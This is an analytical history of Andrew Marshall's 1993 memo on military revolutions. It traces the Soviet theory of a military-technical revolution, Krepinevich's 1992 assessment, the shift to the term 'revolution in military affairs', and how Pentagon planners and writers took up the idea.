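# Andrew Marshall's 1993 memo "Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions"

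## The Soviet idea and the Pentagon office that took it up, to 1992

"Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions" is an internal memorandum that Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA), wrote in the summer of 1993. Its second version is eight pages long and dated 23 August. Marshall argued that finding new ways to fight and to organize forces mattered more than leading in technology. Writers on defense also connect the memo with a change in terms, from "military-technical revolution" (MTR) to "revolution in military affairs" (RMA).

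The strategist Colin Gray says the idea entered public debate by 1993 "at the latest" and credits Marshall and his office with introducing it. He traces the idea to the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, a 1970s American weapons project called Assault Breaker, and Soviet speculation about the future of war.

In 1971 President Nixon, unhappy with long-term strategic thinking in Washington, created the small group of analysts that became ONA. It reported to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Marshall, an economics graduate who had spent two decades at the RAND research institute, led it. The group moved to the Pentagon in 1973, and he ran it there until 2015. Dima Adamsky (2010), in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes a staff of about a dozen who advised the secretary of defense and had their own research budget. They could not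 command forces or allocate money to military programs, and they thought it was up to others to act on what they wrote. Their influence therefore depended on who was secretary. *The Office of Net Assessment and U. S. Defense Policy*, a thesis, finds that it was greatest under Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld and least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen. Weinberger was secretary from 1981 to 1987, the years in which the Soviet theory took its full form.

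A net assessment compares rival militaries, including how each side thinks, organizes and would react to the other. Marshall wrote in 1982 that an American assessment of the nuclear balance should include the best available imitation of a Soviet assessment, using Soviet scenarios and measures of success. He read Soviet military writers himself instead of relying on intelligence summaries, and he paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés whom the CIA generally ignored as too biased. These habits made him likely to take a Soviet theory of war seriously.

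### The Soviet theory

Soviet officers treated forecasting future war as a branch of science. By the early 1970s they had identified two upheavals in twentieth-century warfare, the first caused by tanks and aircraft, the second by nuclear weapons and missiles. According to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), the second matured in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States. Soon afterward, as Adamsky recounts in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the forecasters announced a third, which they attributed to microelectronics, lasers, new sensors and guided munitions.

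Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became its leading advocate. In *Marshal Ogarkov Writes on Victory Anniversary* (1984), he argued that nuclear weapons had produced a "veritable revolution in military matters." Each side now had so many that no first strike could prevent retaliation, he wrote, and adding more was pointless. In a 1984 interview with *Red Star*, the Soviet military newspaper, he said that gains in range and accuracy were making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction." Mary FitzGerald, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, collected many such statements. Her *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987) found that Soviet generals equated the new weapons with nuclear ones in the tasks they could perform, the distances they could reach and the targets they could destroy.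 Ogarkov concluded that adjusting existing methods was no longer enough and that armies needed new forms of combat and new structures.

Much of the evidence for the conventional part of the Soviet theory came from the West. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on attacking in successive waves, or echelons, with the later ones waiting well behind the front. Assault Breaker was an American attempt to hit those waiting tank formations with rockets that released guided bomblets, and in the early 1980s the US Army and NATO each drew up a doctrine of striking deep into the enemy's rear. Western commanders saw these developments as a better way to stop the second echelon, while Soviet readers of the same material saw a change in the nature of war. Adamsky cautions against treating the Soviet theory as just a reply to NATO, because the Soviet debate about a third revolution started before the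 Western doctrines were developed.

The reconnaissance-strike complex was the system in which the theorists expected the new technologies to come together. It works in sequence:

1. Sensors on the ground, in aircraft and on satellites find a target and fix its position.
2. Communication links carry the data to a command post, where automated systems process the reports and help the commander match the target with a weapon in range.
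3. A long-range guided weapon strikes before the target can move.

The gain comes from the links between sensors and weapons, because mobility and deception leave little time to strike a target once it is found. A missile launcher that halts for twenty minutes is safe if word of it takes an hour to reach the battery. An army that shortens this delay across a whole theater can attack many targets at once throughout the enemy's depth, where earlier armies had to fight their way forward line by line.

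In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Andrew Krepinevich, the American officer who later examined the theory for Marshall, summarized what Soviet writers expected to follow. They thought the distinction between front and rear would blur until only "targets" and "non-targets" remained, and that warning time would shrink. A defender who waited for the first blow might already have lost, so defensive operations could well begin with a preemptive strike.

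A Soviet military dictionary defined the complex as a foreign term, and Soviet journals attributed it to the US military, while American specialists called it a purely Soviet innovation. Adamsky judges that the Americans developed the hardware first and that the Soviets credited them with an integrated system they had not yet conceived.

The Soviet Union tested the idea in large maneuvers between 1980 and 1984 but never equipped its forces to carry it out. The economy could not supply the electronics in quantity, and under Mikhail Gorbachev the political leadership would not pay for them. In Afghanistan, Soviet units linked reconnaissance, command and fire in only a few local operations. Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. Adamsky blames a feud with the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan, procurement and control of the General Staff. Some Western analysts had attributed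 the dismissal to Ogarkov's demands for new conventional technology, but FitzGerald found no sign that the Soviet military disagreed about those demands. The idea therefore reached Washington as a forecast backed by exercises but untested in a major war.

ONA also borrowed the Soviet terms for the idea. It first used "military-technical revolution," then changed to "revolution in military affairs" because the second term put less stress on technology.

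### American readers

The CIA translated a Soviet book on scientific progress and the "revolution in military affairs" in 1974, and it obtained articles from the General Staff's classified journal. By the early 1980s its analysts could describe the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex and the army and division levels at which the Soviets meant to use it. But they expected new technology to bring "evolutionary improvements in individual systems," and did not think any foreseeable combination of new technologies would revolutionize warfare.

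Adamsky considers this a failure of comprehension and attributes it to an American habit of looking at technologies one by one. His judgment relies on hindsight. The analysts were forecasting Soviet military power in the 1980s, and they were largely right, since the Soviet Union never fielded the complexes in large numbers. If they were wrong, it was about what a richer country might do with the same technologies.

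A few Americans took the larger claim seriously. General William Odom called the change the "third revolution" in Soviet military affairs, and *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald 1986) adopted the label for Ogarkov's program. FitzGerald concluded that Moscow wanted the option of a conventional war in Europe that would spare the territory of both superpowers. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter campaigned through the 1980s for more thought about how accurate weapons would change war.

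Marshall, too, first used the theory to compete with the Soviet Union. In his 2002 foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, he recalled that his office noticed the Soviet writings in the mid- to late 1970s. Because the Soviets seemed so worried by American reconnaissance and strike systems, the office concluded that the United States should invest more in those systems to worry the Soviets further. Adamsky criticizes senior Pentagon officials of the period for the same arms-race logic. The office did not focus on whether the Soviets were right about war itself until later.

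The question came up in a working group that Marshall led with Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, for the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, a government panel under Wohlstetter and the former Pentagon official Fred Iklé. The group had to look twenty years ahead, and it recommended that planners give special attention to three likely changes, including a period of major change in warfare. In their 1988 report, Marshall and Wolf wrote that Soviet and American experts listed roughly the same important technologies but asked different questions about them. Western studies focused on whether accurate long-range weapons could strengthen deterrence and delay the use of nuclear ones. Soviet writers spent little time on the cost or timing of any single device. They assumed that whole families of technology would arrive eventually, and worked out the effects on tactics, operations and strategy.

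The group said the Soviet theorists might be correct but did not endorse their view. It added that, if the theorists were correct, the effect on American force structure and command would in some cases be deeper than that of nuclear weapons.

### The assessment of July 1992

Marshall assigned Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel on his staff, to test that proposition. Their conversations began as American forces gathered in the Persian Gulf to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. On 19 December 1990 Marshall told a meeting that he wanted to move beyond Cold War comparisons of military strength, and two days later he asked Krepinevich to think about how rapid technical advances might change methods of fighting. On 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign, the two men discussed whether they were watching a fundamental break in military operations. They also asked how they would recognize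 an equivalent of the blitzkrieg, the fast armored warfare with which Germany defeated France in 1940. Formal work started on 1 August.

Historians disagree about how much the Gulf War influenced Marshall and his office, ONA. Adamsky writes that ONA studied the Soviet theory in more detail from 1989, and he treats the war as a "further stimulus." He reports that both American specialists and Soviet officers saw the campaign as a near-perfect version of the offensive that Soviet theorists had described. Stephen Rosen, who re-examined Marshall's role in 2010, concluded that the war was not a major factor in the development of Marshall's thinking. Rosen gives more weight to Marshall's earlier work on Soviet nuclear doctrine and to the intelligence he had seen on Soviet military thought. He adds that the war may have inhibited innovative thinking in the American military as a whole.

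Rosen relied on public material and personal impressions, without the Office of Net Assessment's internal papers, but the dates support his account. The 1988 report preceded the war, and Marshall's foreword traces the origins of the assessment without mentioning it. The war did influence other people. In a cover memorandum to the declassified text of the office's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall told the secretary of defense that Desert Storm, the American-led campaign, had played "a major role" in creating a consensus that a revolution was under way. Adamsky's more modest phrase is consistent with both findings.

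Krepinevich had to decide whether the Soviet theorists were right. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* restates their hypothesis that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command would fundamentally change the conduct of war. Krepinevich concluded that they were right and that the change was at an early stage. He defined an MTR as what occurs when new technologies built into military systems combine with new concepts of operation and organizational change to "alter fundamentally the character and conduct of military operations." By this definition, a change is revolutionary because of its size, however fast or slow it is. He expected this one to last another ten or twenty years, perhaps longer, and thought that military capabilities might grow tenfold or more over recent levels.

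His evidence was historical analogy and the opinions of expert panels. Marshall had convened the panels partly to create a shared vocabulary for the subject, so their agreement is weak support for a forecast. Marshall described the conclusions to the secretary as "somewhat tentative."

The historical part of the argument is better supported. Krepinevich pointed out that France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940. The French had planned to use theirs to fight the First World War more effectively, while the Germans had combined them in a new concept of operation. He wrote that "layering new systems on old doctrine" brings only marginal improvement. Good ideas were not enough either, since British theorists had described armored warfare before the Germans practiced it, but the British army did not reorganize to carry it out.

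He saw the same danger in the victory over Iraq, which might lead Americans to think that the revolution was complete. The United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems well enough to realize a fraction of their potential. Commanders received more information than they could use, while tons of maps never reached the units that needed them, and some staffs worked from grids sketched on paper. Krepinevich described this as "state-of-the-art information systems harnessed to antiquated military organizations." He compared the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle that began to show what massed tanks could do.

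Some of his forecasts were specific enough to check later. He expected tanks, manned aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites to become less central as long-range weapons and sensors improved. He also described a "Streetfighter State," a regional enemy that would avoid a direct contest with American technology. It would turn to terrorism and insurgency, shelter its forces among civilians, and try to make any war long and bloody.

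The advice to senior officials took the form of four problems to manage:

- **Finding the right innovations.** Most American thinking had concerned a large land and air campaign, and Krepinevich wanted the search widened to war at sea, in space and over information.
- **Getting the services to adopt them.** In peacetime, he found, major innovations had depended on senior officers who attracted talented juniors, protected them and opened new routes to promotion.
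- **Buying equipment.** The Pentagon fixed detailed requirements early, at a time when nobody knew what future forces would require. He suggested buying moderate numbers of new weapons for experiments.
- **Working with allies.** The United States had to choose between sharing the new capabilities and keeping a margin over everyone, friends included.

ONA circulated the assessment in July 1992. The generally favorable reviews surprised its authors, because the assessment implied that the services would probably have to reform themselves fundamentally. It may have helped that the reforms did not have to begin at once. Krepinevich saw no need for major near-term changes in defense policy, and Marshall advised the secretary to concentrate first on shrinking the forces without demoralizing them, then start experimenting with new concepts of operation in two or three years.

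## What the 1993 memo says

Marshall's memo ran to eight pages, compared with more than fifty for Krepinevich's assessment of the previous year. Watts and Lawrence both use the memo's second version, of August 1993. Barry Watts, a former air force officer who served two tours in Marshall's office, cites it in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013) as a memorandum for the record, a form officials use to put their views on file without addressing anyone in particular. Lawrence links to the text in a web post, also titled *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, and calls it "nominally the start of the RMA." Watts dates the start of the American debate a year earlier, to the circulation of Krepinevich's assessment.

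The memo is easy to confuse with two other papers from the same office. One is a revised edition of Krepinevich's assessment, finished in July 1993. The other is a note by Marshall headed "RMA Update," which the Air & Space Forces Association's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011) dates to 2 May 1994.

Marshall probably wrote the memo for senior readers. Adamsky, in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that it offered the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a chance to set up bodies to study the revolution. But Adamsky moves between "the memorandum," "the report" and "the assessments" and treats the office's 1992 and 1993 papers together, so a recommendation found only in his account may come from one of the assessments.

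### From "military-technical" to "military affairs"

The titles of these papers roughly date the change of name. The July 1993 assessment still had "military-technical revolution" on its cover. That term was well established by then, and William Owens, later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joked that the Pentagon had paid the Soviet idea its highest compliment by reducing it to an official acronym. In August Marshall wrote simply of "military revolutions." In 1994 two naval officers on his staff, James FitzSimonds and Jan van Tol, published an article on "an emerging revolution in military affairs" in *Joint Force Quarterly*, and by May Marshall was using "RMA" as a heading. The office changed its vocabulary at about the time of the memo, though this does not prove that the memo caused the change.

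According to Adamsky, the objection to "military-technical revolution" was that the phrase overemphasized technology. It suggests that new equipment causes the revolution and that doctrine and organization follow. A defense department that believed this would concentrate on buying equipment and expect doctrine and organization to change on their own. The office's assessments criticized one such habit, using advanced technology as a "force multiplier," meaning a way to do the existing job better.

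In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Watts (2004) notes in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that the American Third Army used satellite navigation receivers to keep the flanks of neighboring units aligned while its whole line swung from north to east. The best German and American armored commanders of the Second World War had been willing to advance without a continuous front. The Third Army had far better equipment than they did but used it to carry out a more cautious plan.

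The term "revolution in military affairs" also covers upheavals in which technology played a small part. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a Hanoverian officer who fought revolutionary France between 1793 and 1795, asked why poorly trained and supplied French troops had beaten professional armies. He credited their larger numbers, unified command and better tactics, but wrote in 1797 that the deeper reason was that a freer nation could put the energies of its whole society into war. Conscripts were plentiful and cheap but lacked the training to fight in the long firing lines of the period, so the French sent out skirmishers to wear the enemy down and then attacked in dense columns. Artillery, roads and maps had improved too, but Watts agrees with most modern scholars that the main changes were social and political.

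Watts then points out that the revolution Americans were predicting in the 1990s was of a different type, because its supporters expected advances in electronics, sensors and stealth to drive it. Krepinevich's definition also started from new technologies. The new name therefore corrected the emphasis but still put technology at the start of the process. It was useful for reminding officials that equipment was only one of the things they had to get right. Kievit and Metz, two analysts who reviewed the literature for the US Army War College in 1995, considered RMA the more holistic term.

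### The central claim

Adamsky gives the fullest paraphrase of the memo's main point. Marshall granted that one would clearly want to have superior technology, but he held that the most important competition is intellectual. The main task is to find the most innovative concepts of operation and forms of organization, and in this way to exploit fully the technologies that exist or are emerging. Set out as an argument, the claim looks like this:

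1. The technologies that matter become available to several countries, so a lead in equipment is temporary.
2. Among countries with similar equipment, the advantage goes to those that find the best concepts of operation and change their organizations to suit.
3. The most important competition is therefore the intellectual one.

The conclusion is Marshall's, but support for the first premise comes mainly from the 1992 and 1993 assessments, in which a lead in concepts and organization was expected to last far longer than a lead in weapons.

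The first premise holds only if rivals have the money, the industry and a reason to catch up. They have often had all three. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on atomic weapons in 1949 and reached parity in intercontinental nuclear arms by the early 1970s. But parity took more than two decades, and even a temporary lead of that length is valuable. The premise is also easier to defend for single weapons than for large systems. Watts observes that many countries make short-range guided weapons and will sell them to anyone who can pay, but the networks that find moving targets and direct weapons to them have proved extremely hard to build and keep running in combat.

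The assessments made a stronger claim, that an advantage in ideas lasts longer than one in equipment, which is true only if rivals are slow to copy ideas. The history Watts recounts does not show that they are. Germany's armored forces overran Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. Soviet armor stopped them at Kursk in 1943, and by 1944 the US Army had a higher density of motorized forces working with tactical aircraft than the Germans did. So Germany's lead in ideas lasted about four years, much less than the American lead in nuclear arms. The Royal Navy invented carrier aviation during the First World War but had fallen behind both the United States and Japan by the late 1930s.

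Marshall's conclusion can hold without the stronger claim. An advantage that ends quickly may still decide a war if a country uses it in time, and four years was long enough to defeat France. But the examples do weaken any hope that one good idea would keep the United States ahead for decades, so it would have to keep looking for new ones.

The second premise holds only if the same equipment can be used in several ways, with very different results. Laser-guided bombs are a good example. The US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 of them in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and more than 5,100 were direct hits. Yet according to Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, the service did not wholeheartedly make guided weapons the core of its strike operations until 1991, almost twenty years later. Part of the reason was that the laser needed clear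 air, and European weather is often cloudy. Watts puts more weight on the culture of fighter pilots, who prized individual skill at dive bombing and found reasons to ignore a weapon that made this skill less important.

Another case in the same study fits much less well. When two submerged submarines fight, each can move in three dimensions, so an unguided torpedo has little chance of hitting. The only alternative to guided torpedoes was a nuclear warhead, and the US Navy began turning to guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended. It later needed faster ones, because the first Soviet nuclear submarines could outrun its Mark-37 torpedo. The 55-knot Mark-48 did not enter service until the early 1970s. A new concept of operation probably could not have made up for a torpedo slower than its target. Marshall had insisted that Watts study a wide range of cases from different services,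 and in some of them engineering turned out to matter most.

FitzSimonds and van Tol began their article with another example that is awkward for Marshall's claim, a nineteenth-century complaint that Britain had gone from 149 first-class warships to two, the ironclad *Warrior* and its sister ship. Armor had made the other ships useless against a modern opponent, whatever tactics they used. Marshall's claim is more plausible for periods when several countries already have the new equipment and nobody is sure how to use it. He thought the 1990s would be such a period, like the 1920s and 1930s.

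### Armored warfare between the wars

Marshall said that Soviet writings of the 1970s first drew his attention to the interwar period as a model of major change in warfare. Armored warfare became the standard example among people close to his office, and its equipment, concept and organization are fairly easy to tell apart.

France and Germany both had the equipment, meaning tanks, aircraft and radios. The German concept was to break through on a narrow front and keep moving into the rear. Watts describes mobile units that did not wait to form a continuous front or worry much about the troops on their flanks. The organization was the panzer division, which combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them. A commander who had to borrow infantry from a slower formation could not have carried out the concept, however well he understood it. British theorists of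 armored warfare were in roughly this position.

Watts suggests judging what such a combination achieves by two rough measures, how quickly each side can decide and act and how many good options each still has. When the Germans attacked in May 1940, they could head for either Paris or the Channel coast, and the defenders had to allow for both. Five days later the panzer units began to turn toward the Channel, and by then the course of the campaign had made Paris a much less attractive choice. If the tanks had moved at the pace of marching infantry, the French would not have faced this problem, because they would have had time to see where the attack was going.

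The case also shows how hard it is to recognize the best concept in peacetime. Krepinevich wrote in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994) that it took the Second World War to convince the world's major armies of what blitzkrieg could do, and that much of the German army had needed convincing too. It also took the war to persuade the American and Japanese navies that carriers would replace battleships at the center of the fleet. If even the militaries that succeeded with these concepts were unsure of them beforehand, then "finding the best concept" has to mean trying several and being ready to back one on incomplete evidence, rather than proving one in advance.

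Marshall also wanted American officers to think consciously in terms of a revolution. He observed that German and British officers between the wars had not done so. Soviet theorists had regularly diagnosed such periods, and he believed that the earlier a military recognized one, the better it would manage its forces. This is reasonable, but the interwar record does not show that armies do better when they believe they are living through a revolution. Germany developed armored warfare without that belief, and the record shows that armies can innovate successfully by working on particular military problems.

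### What the new warfare might be

On the third of the memo's eight pages, Marshall speculated that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach." On the same page he described Desert Storm as the "first trial of new technology and new ways of operating." Both quotations come from Watts, who took them from the memo's second version.

Watts proposes calling an attack "long-range" if it needs a network that can find a target and pass on its position almost immediately. By this test, a drone strike that a crew in Nevada carries out in Pakistan is long-range even if the missile flies only a few miles, while an attack on a fixed building whose location has been known for weeks is short-range. Watts shows that distance does not define the term well, because a modern glide bomb released by a fast, high-flying aircraft can travel about 70 nautical miles, farther than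 the Assault Breaker missiles that engineers of the 1970s considered long-range.

The test helps show how far the change had gone by the 1991 Gulf War. On its first night, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit a telephone exchange in central Baghdad with a single laser-guided bomb. Intelligence officers had identified the building, a written order had assigned it to the aircraft, and the pilot found it with his own sensors. Watts says this was essentially the process American bombers had used against Germany and Japan. But F-117s struck 40 percent of the strategic targets while flying only 2 percent of the sorties, and a later Pentagon study estimated that one ton of guided weapons typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones.

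American aircraft had almost no success in destroying Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a launcher had just revealed its position by firing near them. Less than 8 percent of the munitions that American forces used in the air campaign were guided. Most parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex were present in the Gulf, but nobody had joined them into a system that could find a fleeting target and hit it in time. "First trial" was therefore an accurate description, and a more cautious one than the Soviet judgment that the campaign had integrated reconnaissance, control and fire "into a single whole" for the first time.

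Marshall put no firm date on what would come next. Watts recalls that the speed of the change was "anyone's guess," though many American observers assumed that other countries would adopt the new methods fairly quickly. Watts's 2007 study presents precision strike as a hypothesis about one direction the change might take. A claim that something "might" become dominant at an unstated time is hard to disprove, but the wording also accurately reflected how little anyone knew.

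The office's assessments went further, naming information warfare as well as precision strike. In the July 1993 edition, the office predicted that the hardest part would be getting the services to operate together and connecting their networks at higher and higher levels. That prediction supports Marshall's general argument because it treats organization as the main difficulty. However, the form of warfare he singled out closely resembled the one Soviet writers had described a decade earlier. Watts uses "long-range precision strike" and "reconnaissance strike" as near synonyms. By 1993 the Americans had tested much of the equipment in a war, but they still relied heavily on the Soviet theorists for the concept.

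### Using the quiet years

This gap explains the memo's main recommendation. Marshall saw "no immediate large challenges" ahead and wanted the United States to use the time for "a more active search for insights" into how doctrine, concepts of operation and organization should change in the long run. Lawrence quotes the sentence in full and recommends reading the whole memo slowly.

The 1993 memo was more urgent than the message Marshall had sent with the 1992 assessment, when he was willing to let experiments wait. Now he put the search for ideas ahead of everything else. He reasoned that the Soviet collapse had given the United States time, and that a military can risk failed experiments when it has no major enemy. Adamsky connects this advice to the usual practice of Marshall's office, which preferred diagnosis to prescription. Marshall thought that asking the right questions mattered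 more at an early stage than having the right answers.

The second part of the memorandum's advice, according to Adamsky, was to encourage the services to assign their very best people to think about future warfare. In the Soviet Union, thousands of officers in the General Staff and the military academies did this work, while Marshall had about a dozen people. Adamsky argues that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff could not fill the gap, because their members spent much of their effort defending the interests of their own services and their staff did not attract the most able thinkers. Their professional journal, *Joint Force Quarterly*, first appeared in 1993, whereas the Soviet General Staff had published a journal of military theory since the late 1920s. The army, navy, air force and marines each controlled their own doctrine, so a search for new concepts would have little effect without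 them.

Asking the services for their best officers created an incentive problem, because officers advance by commanding units, and spending several years thinking about the wars of 2015 could hurt their chances of promotion. To address this, the assessments proposed new promotion paths and changes to officer education and to how the Pentagon bought equipment. Historical research funded by Marshall's office gave the idea some support. Allan Millett and Williamson Murray concluded from it that the militaries best prepared for battle had cultures that made "serious learning, study, and intellectual honesty" central to an officer's preparation for war.

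It is less certain whether quiet years are a good time for such work. In Watts's study of guided weapons, military communities adopted them early when they faced an urgent problem that older weapons could not solve. Submariners did so after 1945, and fighter pilots did so when they had to stop Soviet bombers before the bombers released nuclear weapons. Where an older method still worked tolerably well, officers could keep using it for decades. A period without large challenges gives them time to think, but it also leaves most of their existing methods looking good enough. Marshall was asking for a search, which needs less pressure than adoption does. Adoption would require somebody with authority over budgets and promotions to act on what the search found, and his office had no such authority.

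## How the memo was taken up and cited from 1994

Within months of the memo, the Pentagon's leaders were organizing a search for new concepts of operation, which Marshall had no authority to order. William Perry, who became secretary of defense in February 1994, set up a steering group to coordinate all the department's work on the revolution in military affairs. A Pentagon memorandum of 2 March authorized five task forces under it. Lesser (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Its Effect on the Future Army*, a paper by an army colonel at the Naval War College, lists their subjects. Four task forces each studied a type of operation: combined-arms maneuver across a whole theater, deep precision strike, forward operations, and smaller missions such as special operations and peacekeeping. The fifth had to propose ways to encourage innovation in technology, doctrine, operational concepts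 and organization, the task closest to what Marshall had asked for.

The Air & Space Forces Association says that Marshall led the steering group, while Lesser says that the deputy secretary of defense chaired it. Lesser was writing in June 1994 and had the authorizing memorandum, so his account of who chaired the group is more reliable, though Marshall may have directed much of the work. The memo's role is less clear. According to Adamsky, Marshall had offered the secretary a chance to create such groups. But Krepinevich's assessment had been circulating since 1992, and Perry, who had overseen Pentagon research in the late 1970s, had his own view of the subject.

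The Office of Net Assessment helped the Army War College hold a conference on the revolution in April 1994. From that August, according to the office's *Dominating Maneuver Workshop VI Summary Report*, it ran workshops and war games with the army on how forces would maneuver in future wars. The Defense Department also sponsored roundtables for the separate services. Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, report that the army, navy and air force officers each identified the same obstacle, the lack of a culture that "nurtures innovators, revolutionaries, or entrepreneurs." This obstacle would also make it hard for Marshall to get the services' best people, whom he had asked for. The navy's group wanted an organization with no day-to-day duties to develop concepts for about 2020.

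### What Marshall asked for next

At the steering group's first meeting, Perry recalled that the Carter administration had maintained force size and research spending while cutting readiness and equipment purchases. It was betting that later budgets would fund weapons based on this research, and they did. In 1994 the department was maintaining readiness and research while shrinking the forces and limiting purchases. Perry asked whether this was a good bet on the future.

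Marshall replied in his "RMA Update" of 2 May 1994. Since the country faced no immediate large threat, he would cut the forces further "if I had to," and even let readiness fall in some units. He would spend the savings on longer-term goals and on "the intellectual problems" that the revolution posed, including the search for ideas he had asked for in the 1993 memo.

He complained that defense planning concentrated on two near-term regional wars against medium-sized opponents with no nuclear weapons or special technical ability, and paid little attention to major rivals who might emerge in 20 to 30 years. He wanted the Pentagon to spend the next 10 to 20 years experimenting with new concepts and organizations, and to build some new equipment for those experiments. He wrote that new weapons should be designed around the most effective concepts of operation, and that the United States should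 aim to lead in concepts and organization even more than in technology.

Marshall called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture," though a plausible one. Giving up existing units for a conjecture is reasonable only if the near-term risk is low and falling behind later would be very damaging, and Marshall believed both. A commander who expected to fight one of the two regional wars had less reason to agree.

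In May 1995 Marshall described the hypothesis to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He now expected war to change over twenty to fifty years, a longer period than before. *Signs of a Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) quotes two parts of his testimony. In the first, he said that long-range precision weapons, linked to very effective sensors and command systems, would come to dominate much of warfare. Forces would mostly destroy an enemy from a distance instead of closing with him. In the second, on information warfare, he said that commanders had wanted control of the air for sixty or seventy years because it made every other operation easier. He thought early superiority in information might become just as important.

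Both passages describe capabilities. People who knew Marshall's views only from these quotations would have thought the revolution was about missiles and networks, and missed his claim that concepts and organization mattered more. The magazine said that the idea had a "credibility problem." The word "revolution" suggested a sudden event, though this one might take fifty years, and some enthusiasts exaggerated how much of the old way of fighting it would replace.

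### From study to policy

By November 1996 Marshall wanted to know how far this research had progressed, and his office hired the contractor SAIC to run a two-day conference in Virginia for officers, academics, congressional staff and employees of defense companies. According to Brown and Furrow's *Revolution in Military Affairs Conference* (1997), Marshall said in his opening remarks that the studies had produced several hypotheses but no definite conclusions, and that it was time to start moving to experimental units. He compared the state of knowledge to that of the 1920s, when most people expected aircraft to scout for the fleet and dismissed the idea that they could sink a warship. He also thought the coming change might go deeper than the one between the world wars, which had added new arms to the services but left most of their operations unchanged.

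The army and the Marine Corps had already begun large experiments, although both said that these differed from true tests of a revolution. Participants agreed that they had made little progress on how to measure the effectiveness of a revolutionary force. The conference report warned that analysts would have to use unsuitable models and would draw wrong conclusions from them, as if the services had planned for the Second World War with models of the First. The lack of a measure was a serious gap in Marshall's program, because experiments could not identify the best concept of operation without one. Some participants feared committing to a set of concepts too early, because a rival could wait for the technology to mature and then find better ones.

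Official support was growing faster than this evidence. Stephen Biddle, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote in August 1996 that the idea had moved toward government policy too quickly for scholars to examine its premises. Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, says that the Quadrennial Defense Reviews, which Congress had newly required, gave the idea "gravity assists," a spaceflight term for the speed that a craft already in motion gains by passing a planet. Gray was writing about the reviews as a group, so his remark does not show how much the first one, in 1997, contributed.

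The National Defense Panel, an outside group that reported the same year, came closer to Marshall's position. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NDP and the Transformation Strategy*, the panel thought the United States could accept more risk in the near term. It wanted to move $5 billion to $10 billion a year from existing accounts into new work, including joint experiments. Marshall had proposed much the same trade-off to Perry in 1994. But the panel hoped to find the money by closing bases and simplifying procurement, rather than by making the cuts to fighting units that Marshall had been willing to make.

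### The argument in print

Many readers first met Marshall's argument in articles by people who had worked for him. In *Revolutions in Military Affairs*, FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994) named three preconditions for a revolution: engineers must turn new technologies into practical military systems, officers must develop doctrine for using them, and the institution must accept the change and reorganize. They wrote that the name changed to "revolution in military affairs" because the older term stressed technology, the same reason Adamsky later gave. They credited the new name to a growing recognition that doctrine and organization mattered, not to any one document.

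They shared Marshall's view that peacetime was the time to experiment, and they rejected small budgets as an excuse. Germany had developed blitzkrieg under the restrictions of the Versailles Treaty, and the US Navy had developed carrier aviation when money was short and treaties limited its ships. But they conceded that countries have a poor record of innovation when they cannot picture a well-defined military problem, and they thought the 1990s were such a period. Watts later pointed to the same difficulty in a study of guided weapons.

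FitzSimonds and van Tol especially wanted junior officers to write about the revolution, which few had done. They told a story about Dwight Eisenhower, who began an article on tank doctrine soon after the First World War. The army's chief of infantry told him that his ideas were dangerous and that he would face a court-martial if he published anything incompatible with infantry doctrine.

Krepinevich's article in The National Interest applied the argument to a much longer period. He counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the infantry who defeated mounted knights to nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, armies in the 1550s acquired muskets that could pierce plate armor at a hundred meters but were slow to load. The Dutch got around this in the 1590s by drawing up their men in long lines, so that one rank fired while the others reloaded, which kept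 up a nearly continuous stream of fire.

Krepinevich concluded that in all his cases the major militaries had gained access to the new technology fairly quickly, and that those that fell behind had usually failed to create new concepts and organizations. This supports Marshall's premise that a lead in equipment is temporary, but some of Krepinevich's own examples fit it poorly. In the artillery revolution of the fifteenth century, wealth mattered at least as much as ideas. The cannon that broke down castle walls were very expensive, and by 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. Rich states used their guns to subdue weaker neighbors, which gave them the revenue to buy more.

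The number ten also depends on what counts as a revolution. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler counted a change as a revolution only if it transformed a whole society. Metz and Kievit point out that only two had met that definition, one agricultural and one industrial. Because the totals differed so much, the Pentagon could not use the historical record to estimate how often to expect a revolution.

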